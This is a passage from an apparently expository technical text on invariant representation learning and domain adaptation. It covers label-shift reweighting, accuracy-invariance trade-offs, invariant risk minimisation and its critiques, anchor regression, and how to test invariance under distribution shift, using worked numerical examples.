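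Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on datasets of handwritten digits, postal digits and house numbers. In all four pairings they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly in the first few iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept rising. They attribute the fall to differences in how often each digit occurs. The curves are consistent with this explanation, but they do not rule out that classes were mismatched, as in the constructed example. Stopping training when target accuracy peaks would help, but an engineer cannot locate the peak without target labels.

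### Reweighting the classes before matching

Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, prove that when class frequencies differ between two domains, no transformation of the input can make the joint distribution of representation and label the same in both. The joint distribution includes how often each label occurs, which an encoder can't change because it transforms only the inputs.

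They also show that an encoder usually cannot match the domains both overall and class by class. Suppose healthy recordings have the same distribution of representations in both domains, and so do sick ones. The overall distributions still differ, because the two groups are split evenly in the hospital recordings and nine to one in the phone recordings. Both kinds of match are possible only if the class distributions are linearly dependent, as when two classes have the same distribution.

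Despite the impossibility result, one classifier can be right about everything in both domains if the domains match within each class and the classes do not overlap. If the classes overlap, the best answer can depend on how common each class is. For example, a representation might occur in 2% of recordings of healthy people and 3% of recordings of sick people. In the hospital, a recording with this representation comes from a sick person 60% of the time. Among the phone recordings, it comes from a healthy person 86% of the time, because healthy people are much more common there.

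The remedy is to give the source the target's class frequencies before matching. Tachet des Combes and colleagues weight each source example of class y by

w_y = frequency of y in the target / frequency of y in the source.

Healthy hospital recordings receive a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and sick ones 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The discriminator then compares the phone recordings with reweighted hospital recordings in which healthy people have 90% of the total weight, so matching the two distributions no longer forces healthy and sick recordings together.

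The target frequencies are unknown, but they can be estimated from the classifier's predictions. Suppose it labels as healthy 80% of the hospital recordings from healthy people, 30% of those from sick people, and 75% of all the phone recordings. If p is the true share of healthy people among the phone recordings, then 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.75, so p = 0.9. With more classes, this becomes a system of equations. Tachet des Combes and colleagues solve it by least squares with non-negative weights after each pass through the data, then average the result with the previous weights.

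The estimate assumes generalized label shift, meaning that each class has the same distribution of representations in both domains. If phone microphones distort the sound so that the classifier recognises only 70% of healthy people in phone recordings, it labels 66% of those recordings "healthy", and the equation gives p = 0.72 instead of 0.9. The calculation also requires every target class to occur in the source, and the classifier's predictions to differ enough between classes for the equations to have a unique solution.

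Under generalized label shift, the source and target errors sum to at most twice the error on the worst source class. For example, if no source class has an error above 3%, the two errors sum to at most 6%. Reweighted matching produces generalized label shift if the representations of each class occupy their own region, separate from the other classes, and that region is the same in both domains. Checking this condition requires target labels. The encoder that reverses the classes violates the condition, and reweighting doesn't help there because all the weights equal 1.

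Tachet des Combes and colleagues compared DANN with a reweighted version. In VisDA, the source images are synthetic and the target images are real. Office-31 and Office-Home contain pictures of everyday objects from several sources. For the "unbalanced" rows, they kept only 30% of the source examples from half of the classes. The table gives percentage accuracy on the target domain, and the last column shows results when the method was given the true weights.

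| Data | No adaptation | DANN | Reweighted, estimated | Reweighted, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 77.2 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 95.3 |
| VisDA | 48.4 | 61.9 | 63.5 | 64.2 |
| Office-31 | 77.8 | 82.7 | 83.9 | 85.3 |
| Digits, unbalanced | 75.7 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
| VisDA, unbalanced | 49.0 | 52.9 | 60.2 | 62.1 |
| Office-Home, unbalanced | 51.3 | 51.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |

Plain matching helped a great deal when the two domains had similar class frequencies, but it added only half a point on the unbalanced Office-Home data. Reweighting recovered much of the missing improvement. On 100 more digit tasks with random subsets of classes, the reweighted version beat DANN every time, by an average of 6.55 points. Its advantage grew with the difference in class frequencies between the domains.

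Nearly all of the gain came from reweighting the discriminator's loss. On the unbalanced digits, applying the true weights only to that loss reached 94.4%, while applying weights only to the classifier's loss reached 84.5%. This method's classifier weights make all classes count equally, rather than in proportion to their target frequencies. Luo and Ren show that the target frequencies are the right choice when classes overlap. With these weights and feature distributions that match perfectly within each class, a classifier's weighted source error equals its target error.

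These accuracies are optimistic because Tachet des Combes and colleagues report each method's best test accuracy at any point in training, which an engineer could not identify without target labels. They did this to be fair to DANN, whose accuracy falls as training continues, so reweighting may have a larger advantage in practice than the table shows.

The experiments are from 2020, so they do not show how much matching would improve a large recent encoder such as DINOv3, which may already represent the same object similarly across styles. The lower bounds still apply to such an encoder, because they do not depend on how it was trained. The engineer can estimate the class frequencies with a frozen encoder and a small classifier, without adversarial training.

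### Plotting accuracy against invariance

Every encoder can be described by how much information its representation Z contains about the label Y and how much it contains about A, the domain or any other attribute that the representation should hide. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2022) plots these two quantities as mutual information in bits, with I(Y; Z) on the horizontal axis and I(A; Z) on the vertical axis. The ideal encoder would lie in the bottom right corner, where Z contains all the information about the label and none about the domain.

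If the label and the domain are related, no encoder can reach that corner. For two classes and two domains, and an input that determines both label and domain, Zhao and colleagues calculate two end points. With the coughs and equally many recordings from each domain, they are:

| Requirement | Bits about the label | Bits about the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal nothing about the domain | 0.48 | 0 |
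| Keep everything about the label | 0.88 | 0.15 |

The second encoder outputs the true label. The first can use three codes. It gives one code to 50% of the recordings in each domain, all from healthy people, and another to 10%, all from sick people. The remaining 40% get the third code, and they come from sick people in the hospital and healthy people on the phones. A classifier has to be wrong about one of these two groups, so this encoder reaches the 40% total error exactly.

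Every point on the straight line between the end points is also attainable, because the engineer can choose one of the two encoders at random for each input and record the choice in the representation. If a trained encoder lies above and to the left of the line, some mixture of the two reveals more about the label and no more about the domain. For example, an encoder with 0.60 bits about the label and 0.12 about the domain is worse than a mixture with the same 0.12 bits about the domain, which would keep about 0.81 bits about the label. An encoder that passes this test is not necessarily optimal, since encoders beyond the line may also exist.

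Zhao and colleagues applied the test to census data, where the task was to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year without revealing their gender. An ordinary network kept 0.216 bits of information about income and 0.092 about gender. Adversarial training lowered these to 0.202 and 0.068, a fairly good trade-off. In theory, an encoder could keep 0.628 bits about income while revealing nothing about gender. Both networks fall far short of this, but the calculation assumes that the census answers determine income exactly. They do not, so no encoder could close the whole gap.

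### Tracing the curve and choosing a point

Adversarial training gives one point for each λ, and the training may stop at a poor solution. Sadeghi and colleagues therefore restrict the encoder to functions built from kernels, for which they can compute the best solution directly. Each number in the representation is a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training examples. They choose the weights to maximise

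(1 − λ) · Dep(Z, Y) − λ · Dep(Z, S),

where S is the attribute to hide. Dep adds up the squared covariances between each number in the representation and a range of functions of the label or attribute, so it also detects relations that are not straight lines.

The solution is a list of directions, each with a score, and the encoder keeps those whose score is not negative. Suppose one direction has a dependence of 0.5 on the label and 0.2 on the attribute, and another has 0.1 and 0.3. If the directions stayed fixed as λ changed, the first would have a positive score for λ below about 0.71 and the second only for λ below 0.25. Raising λ thus removes dimensions from the representation. In the actual calculation, the directions also change with λ.

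Their measure can detect dependence that some adversaries miss. Suppose the representation contains the cosine of an angle and the attribute is the sine of the same angle. If the cosine is 0.8, the sine is 0.6 or −0.6. When both are equally likely, an adversary trained on squared error does best by always predicting 0, as it would without the representation. It misses the dependence even though the representation reveals the size of the attribute. This matters for numerical attributes such as age. With only two domains, the best prediction under squared error is the probability of one domain given the representation, so a sufficiently flexible adversary would detect any dependence.

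The curve is near-optimal only for kernel encoders, and only if the representation is approximately normally distributed, because otherwise the measure can miss some kinds of dependence. Kernels also work poorly on raw pixels, so for photographs of faces Sadeghi and colleagues first computed 256 features with a pretrained network. An engineer could apply the kernel method to the output of any frozen encoder in the same way.

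To choose a point, the engineer trains encoders for many values of λ (Sadeghi and colleagues used 70 on their real datasets) and uses held-out data to measure each one's accuracy and dependence. If a privacy or fairness rule limits the dependence, the best choice is the most accurate encoder within that limit. Domain adaptation has no such rule, because the microphone that recorded a cough doesn't need to be kept secret. The aim is accuracy on the target domain. For the coughs, the end of the line that keeps everything about the label and 0.15 bits about the domain is therefore better.

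Held-out source data cannot show where target accuracy is highest, so a small labelled sample from the target is very useful. With 400 labelled phone recordings and an accuracy near 90%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. A sample of this size is too small to distinguish between two similar values of λ, but it would easily reveal an encoder that has merged or reversed the classes.

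## Keeping only relations that hold across environments

When only the source domain has labels, an engineer cannot tell from matched feature distributions whether the encoder has swapped the classes in the other domain. With labels from a second environment, the engineer can check whether the features relate to the label in the same way in both. Several methods use this comparison to decide which features a classifier may rely on. They allow a feature value to be more common in one environment than another, as long as its relation to the label stays the same.

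*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with photographs of cows and camels. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% in another. In the pooled photographs, green looks like a reliable sign of a cow. Comparing the countries shows that the strength of this link varies, while the animal's shape indicates a cow equally well in both. Shuffling all the data together, as is usually done, destroys this information.

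### Testing every set of variables

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into a statistical test called invariant causal prediction. If a set of variables S consists of all the direct causes of the label Y and nothing else, then the distribution of Y given S stays the same when anything else changes, except the process that produces Y itself. In the linear version, this means that

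Y = μ + γ·X_S + noise,

with the same μ, γ and noise distribution in every environment. A fast version of the test works as follows:

1. For each subset of the input variables, fit one linear regression to the pooled data.
2. Compare the residuals (the actual labels minus the predicted ones) between environments, and reject the subset if their mean or variance differs significantly.
3. Keep only the variables that appear in every subset that passed.

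At a significance level of 5%, there is at least a 95% probability that every variable kept belongs to the true set. The true set passes a valid test at least 95% of the time, and when it does, step 3 cannot keep any variable outside it. The engineer only needs to know that whatever changed between the environments did not act on the label directly.

The method protects against false discoveries by keeping few variables. With only one environment, the empty set passes, so the method keeps nothing. If two different variables each pass on their own, it also keeps neither. Each additional variable doubles the number of subsets to test, which exceeds a million at 20 variables, so the method can't be used on the pixels of a photograph.

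An example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows the purpose and a possible drawback of such a test. The label is Y = X₁ + noise, and a second input, X₂ = Y + noise, is an effect of the label. The noise in X₂ has variance 1. Both X₁ and the noise in Y have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The table gives the best regression weights.

| Inputs used | Weights, variance 10 | Weights, variance 20 |
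|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on X₁ has the same weight in both environments. But its mean squared error is 10 in one and 20 in the other, while a regression on both inputs has an error below 1. Dropping X₂ therefore makes predictions much less accurate unless its relation to the label changes. If something later fixes X₂ at a million, a regression that gives it a weight of 0.9 will be wrong by about 900,000.

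Invariant causal prediction would reject even X₁ here, because the variance of the residuals differs between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore required only that the best predictor stay the same.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) also learns the features, so it can start from pixels. It trains a representation Φ and a classifier w to minimise

Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ), subject to w being a best classifier on Φ in every training environment e,

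where R^e is the average loss in environment e. Each constraint contains a training problem of its own, which makes this objective hard to optimise. The practical version, IRMv1, minimises

Σ_e [R^e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R^e(w·Φ) at w = 1)²].

Here Φ outputs the prediction itself, and w is a single number that multiplies it. The slope is the rate at which the loss in environment e changes as w moves away from 1. If the slope is not zero, scaling all predictions slightly up or down would lower the loss in that environment, so w = 1 is not the best classifier there. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty on this slope relative to the ordinary training loss.

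Arjovsky and colleagues show why a more obvious penalty, the distance between the best classifiers of the different environments, works poorly. If the representation shrinks X₂ almost to nothing, the regression compensates with a very large weight, so the penalty does not fall smoothly to zero as X₂ disappears.

In *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, Zhang and Li (2026) nevertheless combine a penalty of this kind with an adversarial term that removes information about the hospital. They trained on patient records from three hospital systems and tested on a fourth. AUROC, the probability that a patient who had the predicted outcome receives a higher risk score than one who did not, was 0.842 with both terms, 0.834 without the invariance penalty, and 0.819 with ordinary training. The invariance penalty therefore added 0.008. The tables give no error bars,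 and a single held-out hospital system is little evidence for a difference of that size.

For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training environments extends to all environments if the training environments are diverse enough and number more than about d − r + d/r, where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of dimensions the representation keeps. With 20 inputs and 10 dimensions, that means more than 12 environments. They call this result pessimistic because the required number of environments grows with the number of parameters in the representation. In their experiments, two environments were often enough. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear networks.

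The environments also have to follow different distributions, so comparing two random halves of one dataset reveals nothing. Splitting the data by a variable can create differences, but it can also destroy the stable relation. Peters and colleagues show that the split preserves the relation if the label doesn't influence the splitting variable, for example because that variable was fixed before the label.

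### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task is to separate digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier that identifies every digit correctly by its shape is right only 75% of the time. They then assigned the colours so that how often colour agrees with the label differs between environments. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each cue gives the correct label.

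| Cue | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Colour | 80 | 90 | 10 |

If the training environments are equally large, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time in the pooled data. This makes it more reliable than shape, so the most accurate classifier follows colour whenever the two disagree. Ordinary training therefore tends towards 85% accuracy in training and 10% in the test.

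The IRMv1 penalty can detect this. Let the labels be +1 and −1 and the loss be the squared error. Suppose a classifier predicts 0.7 for one colour and −0.7 for the other. The slope is 0.14 in the first environment, where these predictions are too strong, and −0.14 in the second, where they are too weak. A classifier that uses only shape and predicts 0.5 or −0.5 has a slope of zero in both. It has the lowest training error of all predictors with no penalty, so a large enough λ leads to it.

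In practice, accuracy falls short of 75%. In *GRIT*, Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) trained classifiers on frozen CLIP features of coloured digits. Averaged over ten runs, test accuracy was 17.0% with ordinary training and 59.9% with IRMv1. They chose settings such as λ on held-out environments whose colour frequencies differed from those in training. If they had validated on the training environments, colour would have done better than shape.

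The shape classifier is the better choice only because of how the test environment was set up. Colour is the better cue whenever it is right more than 75% of the time in use. Relying on shape lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points if the training frequencies persist, and raises it by 65 if colour reverses as in the test. An engineer who considers only these two possibilities and wants the highest expected accuracy should prefer shape if the probability of a reversal is above 13%. The training environments show that the link between colour and label varies, but not how much it will change in use.

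### Objections to invariant risk minimisation

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld et al., 2020) argues that IRM can fail when there are too few environments. Suppose two unreliable features, colour and background, are numbers with equal noise. In one environment, colour shifts by 1 and background by 2, up for one class and down for the other. In a second environment, colour shifts by 2 and background by 1. Neither feature has a stable relation to the label, but their sum shifts by 3 in both environments. IRM will keep the sum because it is informative and looks stable. If both features' relations to the label later reverse, the classifier will perform badly.

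In a third environment where the label moves each feature by 1, the sum would move by only 2, which would expose the problem. Ruling out every such combination in a linear model of this kind requires more environments than unreliable features. This may explain why two environments can be enough for the coloured digits, which have only one unreliable feature.

IRM has a further problem with flexible networks because its penalty depends only on predictions for the training inputs. Such a network can rely on shape for inputs like those and on colour for inputs that look different, without increasing the penalty. IRM may therefore give no protection when engineers need it most, which is when the test data are far from the training data.

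*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath et al., 2021) questions IRMv1, the penalty used in practice. IRMv1 checks only whether multiplying all predictions by a common factor would improve them, and a predictor can pass this check without being invariant. Suppose that shape indicates the right class 90% of the time in every environment, while colour does so 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in another and 10% in the test environment. With squared error as the loss, the predictor with the lowest training error among those with zero penalty predicts the class that shape indicates, with a strength of 0.956 if colour agrees and 0.294 if it disagrees. The table compares its mean squared error with those of two other predictors.

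| Predictor | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Best with no IRMv1 penalty | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary training | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

However large λ is, the IRMv1 objective is lower for the predictor in the middle row than for the one that uses only shape, and the middle-row predictor does worse in the test than ordinary training. All three predictors assign the same labels here, since their sign always follows shape. Only the strength of the predictions suffers, which matters if someone uses them as probabilities.

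Arjovsky and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They noted that a linear check can miss non-invariant predictors, expected the ordinary training loss to remove many of them, and left open whether any would survive both. The calculation shows that some do. Arjovsky and colleagues also suggested a more flexible classifier on top of the representation, which would help in this example. When the cues disagree, the correct average strength is 0.38 in one training environment and 0.50 in the other. A classifier that could adjust these predictions separately would need different settings in the two environments, so the original IRM constraint would reject the representation.

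### When a different relation is stable

IRM assumes that the distribution of the label given the features is stable across environments. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, argue that the right invariance condition depends on how the data arise, and that imposing the wrong one discards useful information. They distinguish three conditions, which correspond to methods already described.

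| What stays the same across environments | Method that aims for it |
|---|---|
| The label, given the features | IRM |
| The features, given the label | Reweighting the classes before matching |
| The features overall | Plain domain-adversarial training |

The second condition fits a label shift. In the cough example, coughs with the same representation usually came from sick people in the hospital but from healthy people on phones, only because sick people were rarer among phone users. IRM would treat this representation as unstable, although correcting for the class frequencies would make it usable.

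Behnam and Wang's method measures how strongly a representation violates each condition and gives the most weight to the one it violates least. Training also includes the prediction loss, because a constant representation would satisfy some of the conditions without being useful. The method considers only three causal structures, and it can tell them apart only if the environments vary in several ways.

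### Setting the size of the shift with anchor regression

Strict invariance protects against changes of any size in an unstable feature, which is excessive if only small changes are likely. Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues introduced in *Anchor regression* (2018), has one parameter that sets the size of the shift to guard against. It uses an anchor A, an observed variable such as the hospital or the year, which shifts the other variables but is not affected by them. For a linear prediction b·X, it splits the error Y − b·X into the part that a linear regression on the anchor can predict and the remainder. It then chooses b to minimise

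mean square of the remainder + γ · mean square of the part the anchor predicts.

With γ = 1, the two parts add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is ordinary regression. With γ = 0, it ignores any error that the anchor can predict. As γ grows without limit, the method approaches a strict form of invariance, in which the errors are unrelated to the anchor and so their average does not shift between environments.

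Suppose a laboratory reading X estimates the severity Y of an illness, and each hospital's machine adds its own offset A:

X = Y + A + ε.

The severity Y and the measurement noise ε both have variance 1 and mean 0. In training, half of the readings come from a machine with an offset of +1 and half from one with an offset of −1. The prediction bX has the error (1 − b)Y − bε − bA, and only the last term depends on the anchor. The objective is therefore

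(1 − b)² + b² + γb²,

which is smallest at b = 1/(2 + γ).

If a new hospital's machine has an offset of s, the mean squared error there is (1 − b)² + b² + s²b², which is the same expression with s² in place of γ. The b chosen for a given γ therefore minimizes the worst-case error over hospitals with offsets between −√γ and √γ. The table gives the mean squared error for three offsets.

| γ | Weight b | Offset 0 | Offset 1 | Offset 3 |
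|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.56 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Ordinary regression is best if new machines differ as much as the training machines did. If the new machines' offsets may be three times as large as those in training, γ should be 9. Strict invariance ignores the reading and does worse than γ = 9 in every column. It would do better only for offsets above about 4.5.

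With several inputs and anchors, the guarantee covers shifts in the directions in which the anchors moved the training data, but not other changes, such as a machine that doubles every reading. The training data determine the best b for each γ, but not γ itself, which the engineer sets according to how large a shift they expect.

*Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) extends the method to nonlinear models, so one can combine it with random forests or neural networks. Its model allows the anchor to shift the inputs, hidden variables and the label, whereas invariant causal prediction rules out direct changes to the label.

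### A claim of strictly lower worst-case error

Mai and Han (2026), in *Learning Invariant Modality Representation for Robust Multimodal Learning*, make a stronger claim for invariance. Their system recognises emotions from speech, text and video, and it splits the representation of each into an invariant part and a part specific to the environment. They present a theorem that a predictor using the invariant part has a strictly lower worst-case error than one using the raw features. The theorem lists three assumptions:

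- The label given the invariant representation has the same distribution in every environment.
- The invariant representation shares more than some positive amount of information with the input.
- The loss is bounded and changes gradually with the prediction.

The coloured digits show that these assumptions are not enough. Suppose colour indicates the correct class 80% of the time in one test environment and 90% in another. A predictor that assigns 75% probability to the class indicated by shape has a mean squared error of 0.1875 in both. One that assigns 85% probability to the class indicated by colour has an error of 0.1625 in the worse environment. All three assumptions hold, but the predictor that uses colour has the lower worst-case error. A predictor on raw features could also ignore colour and match the invariant predictor, so the invariant predictor cannot be strictly better than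 every predictor on raw features.

The proof needs a further condition that the theorem does not list. The error of the raw predictor must vary between test environments by more than

(number of test environments) · (Lε + δ),

where L limits how fast the loss can change, δ is the invariant predictor's estimation error, and ε is the information about the input that the invariant representation has lost. Mai and Han argue that this usually holds because real shifts are large and ε can be made small. But ε counts everything that the representation leaves out, including the colour of a digit or a speaker's habitual smile. A representation that discards a lot of unstable detail therefore has a large ε, which makes the condition harder to meet.

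The proof also assumes that the invariant predictor has the same error in every environment, which doesn't follow from a stable relation to the label. An environment with more ambiguous inputs will have a higher error even if the meaning of each input stays the same. Mai and Han's data often lack environment labels, so their method creates artificial environments by adding different amounts of noise to the features. A representation stable across these noise levels may still change with the speaker or the camera.

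### Learning what to ignore from pairs

Pairs of inputs can show more directly what a classifier should ignore. Bai and colleagues use pairs that share what matters for the task and differ in something irrelevant, such as the same bird in front of two backgrounds. For the coughs, an engineer could record some people with a hospital microphone and a phone at the same time. Such pairs do not need labels.

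Their method, GRIT, works on the output of a frozen encoder φ:

1. For each pair, compute the difference between the two representations, δ_j = φ(x_j) − φ(x_j′).
2. Average the products δ_jδ_j′ over all k pairs, where the prime on δ turns the column into a row. This gives a matrix that records how much the pairs differ in each direction.
3. Find the r directions in which they differ most (the leading eigenvectors of the matrix).
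4. Remove those directions from every representation, and train a classifier on what remains.

Suppose the representation has two numbers, and the members of each pair differ by 2 in the first number and by 0.5 in the second because of noise. If the signs of these differences vary independently, the matrix has 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal and approximately zero elsewhere. With r = 1, GRIT removes the first number completely and keeps the second. A common alternative, prediction consistency, adds the penalty λ(4w₁² + 0.25w₂²) to the training loss, where w₁ and w₂ are the classifier's weights. This penalty usually leaves some weight on the first number and also shrinks the weight on the second, even though the second number may be useful.

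Bai and colleagues compared the two approaches on coloured digits, using 256 pairs that show a digit in both colours, and on Waterbirds, using 240 pairs. Waterbirds consists of photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The table gives test accuracy for the digits and, for Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, both in per cent.

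| Training | Coloured digits | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.0 | 52.7 |
| Ordinary, with consistency penalty | 57.2 | 66.8 |
| Ordinary, with GRIT | 67.9 | 70.1 |
| IRMv1 | 59.9 | 47.8 |
| IRMv1, with GRIT | 70.3 | 78.8 |

IRMv1 on its own helped greatly on the digits but did worse than ordinary training on Waterbirds. GRIT improved both IRMv1 and ordinary training on both datasets. But it had the advantage of pairs that varied exactly the feature that would mislead the classifier, and it relied on validation data with group labels or different colour frequencies to choose r and the other settings.

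GRIT ignores only what the pairs vary. In UrbanCars, a dataset where the background and a nearby object are both misleading cues to the type of car, ordinary training reached 20.4% accuracy on the worst group. GRIT reached 56.7% with 256 pairs that varied only the background and 43.8% with 256 pairs that varied only the object. With 128 pairs of each kind, it reached 71.9%. The mixture helped less when the validation data resembled the training distribution more closely.

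Bai and colleagues also bound the error on new data, assuming that the distribution of the label given some linear projection of the features is stable across environments. With enough pairs, the part of the bound from estimating the directions shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so halving it takes four times as many pairs. This part grows with the noise in the pairs relative to how much they vary in the misleading direction they cover least. If r is too small, misleading directions remain, and if it is too large, useful ones can be removed.

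### Re-estimating the part that changes

Sometimes the relation between the features and the label changes in a way that new data can reveal. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) assumes that one component of this relation is stable and re-estimates the other in each new environment. This requires labels from the training environments but only unlabelled data from the new one.

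Suppose the rate of a disease at each age differs between hospitals. Requiring a stable relation to the label would then exclude age as a predictor on its own. Suppose also that the level of a blood marker depends on the disease and the patient's age in the same way in every hospital. Because the disease influences the marker, the marker is a child of the label in causal terms.

At a given age x, let the marker average g₁(x) among people in class 1 and g₂(x) among people in class 2. Let p be the probability of class 1 at that age in the new hospital. The average marker level over all its patients of age x is then

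g₁(x) · p + g₂(x) · (1 − p).

The engineer learns g₁ and g₂ from the labelled training data and estimates the overall average from the new hospital's unlabelled records. If the class averages are 2 and 0 and the overall average is 1.5, then 2p = 1.5, so class 1 has probability 0.75 at that age. Goddard and Xiang's method uses the same kind of equation as the reweighting method in the previous section, but it estimates how the class probability varies with the input instead of one class frequency for a whole domain.

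In general, they write the relation as

P(Y = y | x) = ρ_y(x, ψ^e(x)),

where ρ_y is the same in every environment and ψ^e changes. In the example, ψ^e is the average marker level at each age in hospital e, and ρ_y is the solution of the equation.

Several conditions must hold:

- The process that produces the child must not change.
- The inputs x must include everything else that directly affects the child, and nothing that the label influences.
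- The child's average must differ between the classes.
- With more than two classes, the method needs one child fewer than there are classes, and their averages must differ in enough ways to give a unique solution. If there are too few, Goddard and Xiang assume a logistic form for the class probabilities.

Small violations can matter. If a new laboratory's readings are 0.2 too high, the overall average becomes 1.7, and the estimate of p rises from 0.75 to 0.85. If the two class averages differed by only 0.2 instead of 2, an error of 0.1 in the overall average would change p by 0.5. We cannot tell from the unlabelled records whether the marker rose because more people are ill or because the laboratory changed.

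When the causal structure is unknown, the algorithm tries different choices of children and inputs. It favours choices that have a low estimated error in the new environment and give the children similar average residuals across the training environments. The number of choices grows exponentially with the number of variables, so larger problems need a partial search. The algorithm checks the residuals only in labelled environments, so it cannot confirm that the children will behave the same way in the new one.

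In simulations with two classes and one suitable child variable, the method averaged about 95% accuracy, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network. The process behind the label changed drastically between training and test while the process behind the child stayed fixed, so these results show how well the method works when its assumptions hold.

Goddard and Xiang also used measurements from a light tunnel, a tabletop device in which light from an LED passes through two polarisers to a set of sensors. The task was to predict whether the green component of the light was at a low, medium or high level. The environments differed in their range of green levels, and each served once as the test environment. The neural-network version of the method was the most accurate in all three cases. Ordinary networks and logistic regression averaged at most about 50% accuracy when the test range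 was low or high, and about 25% when it was medium. The experimenters had changed the green level without altering how the sensors respond to it, so this physical test also satisfied the method's main assumption by design.

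## Testing invariance choices under new shifts

Every method for setting the amount of invariance depends on an assumption about future data, for example that a blood marker will behave the same way in a new hospital. An engineer cannot check this assumption on the training set, so if it is false, the error may not show until the system is in use.

### Training without the variation

The kernel example with four training images is a case of this if the rotated images are missing. With only one upright image per class, there is no second image of the same class to compare, so a kernel's score changes from 1 + w − 2b to 1 − b. On the easy pair of classes, the non-invariant kernel scores 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and the rotation-invariant one scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. MKL therefore puts all the weight on the non-invariant kernel. With the rotated images included, the invariant kernel scored higher, at 1.55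 compared with 1.0.

Suppose the classifier is then used on rotated images. It compares each new image with the two training images and picks the class of the more similar one. For a rotated image, the non-invariant kernel gives a similarity of 0.1 for the correct class and 0.05 for the other, a difference of 0.05. The invariant kernel gives 0.95 and 0.2, a difference of 0.75. If these differences vary between images with a standard deviation of 0.2, the non-invariant classifier, which MKL selected, is wrong on about 40% of rotated images, while the invariant one is almost never wrong. Both are nearly perfect on upright images, so testing on upright images could not have revealed the mistake.

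An engineer can look for missing variation before training. Bouchacourt and colleagues take two images of the same class, transform one, and check whether their representations become more similar. On ImageNet, rotation helped most for velvet, wool, handkerchiefs and envelopes, which have no fixed upright position. The best transformation for each class raised similarity by 3.4% on average, while the best single transformation for all classes raised it by only 0.02%. If a transformation never helps for a class, the images in that class may not vary in that way. The search cannot detect variation that the encoder already ignores, because transforming the image leaves its representation unchanged.

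### What each method does by default

Varma and Ray's penalty removes any invariance that the training images do not require. Augerino's penalty instead widens the range of rotation until the training loss rises enough to stop it. In the easy pair, no rotation turns one class into the other, so the range can grow to the full circle even when all the training images are upright. The system would then be able to handle rotated images that were absent from training.

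The marginal likelihood, which Immer and colleagues also compute from the training data alone, can be equal for both choices, as it was in the example with ten shapes when every shape appeared only upright. So from the same upright images, one method that learns invariance from data can produce no rotation invariance, another can produce full invariance, and a third can score the two equally. The outcome depends on the penalty or the prior because the images contain no evidence about rotation.

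Augerino's default fails when a transformation changes the label but the training set doesn't show the change. Benton and colleagues explain that the method would stop rotating a 6 at the point where it might be a 9, but this requires 9s in the training set. A system trained only to separate 6s from 4s could learn to ignore all rotations, and would then classify any later 9s as 6s.

Published experiments only partly support the contrast between the two penalties. Objects in ImageNet photographs are usually near the centre, yet at its most accurate setting Augerino learned to shift the photographs by up to about 50% of their width and 37% of their height. The penalty widened the range of shifts well beyond the variation in the photographs. But small values of λ brought almost no gain, so the outcome depended on λ as well as on the training loss.

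Training on shifted photographs helped, but averaging predictions over the wide range of shifts at test time lowered accuracy on photographs whose objects were already centred. With λ = 1.0, accuracy was 66.98% when the network averaged its predictions over shifted copies and 67.99% when it classified each photograph without shifting it.

These experiments don't test whether Augerino works on a variation that was missing from training, because the training data for Benton and colleagues' rotated digits and street scenes already contained the rotations. An engineer who expects a new variation therefore has to test for it.

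### Designing the test

A random split puts images from every hospital into both the training and test sets, so it measures accuracy on new patients from the same hospitals. To test a change of hospital, the engineer has to hold out whole hospitals. A suitable procedure is:

1. Divide the data by environment, or by the size of a transformation. With four hospitals, train on two, choose the settings on the third and test on the fourth. For rotation, train on angles up to 15 degrees, choose at 30 and test at 60.
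2. Write down the rule for choosing a setting before looking at any test labels.
3. Train with several strengths of invariance, including none. Tune ordinary training as carefully as the other methods.
4. Measure accuracy on unshifted data and on shifts of several sizes, and plot it for each strength.
5. Repeat the training with different random seeds, and exchange the roles of the environments where possible.

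Choosing the amount of invariance in one environment and testing it in another helps keep an engineer from mistaking luck for robustness. Suppose 20 invariance settings are all 90% accurate at a new hospital, and the engineer compares them on 400 labelled images from it. If their errors are independent, the highest-scoring setting will appear to be about 93% accurate. Testing that setting at another hospital would remove this bias, because those images played no part in choosing it.

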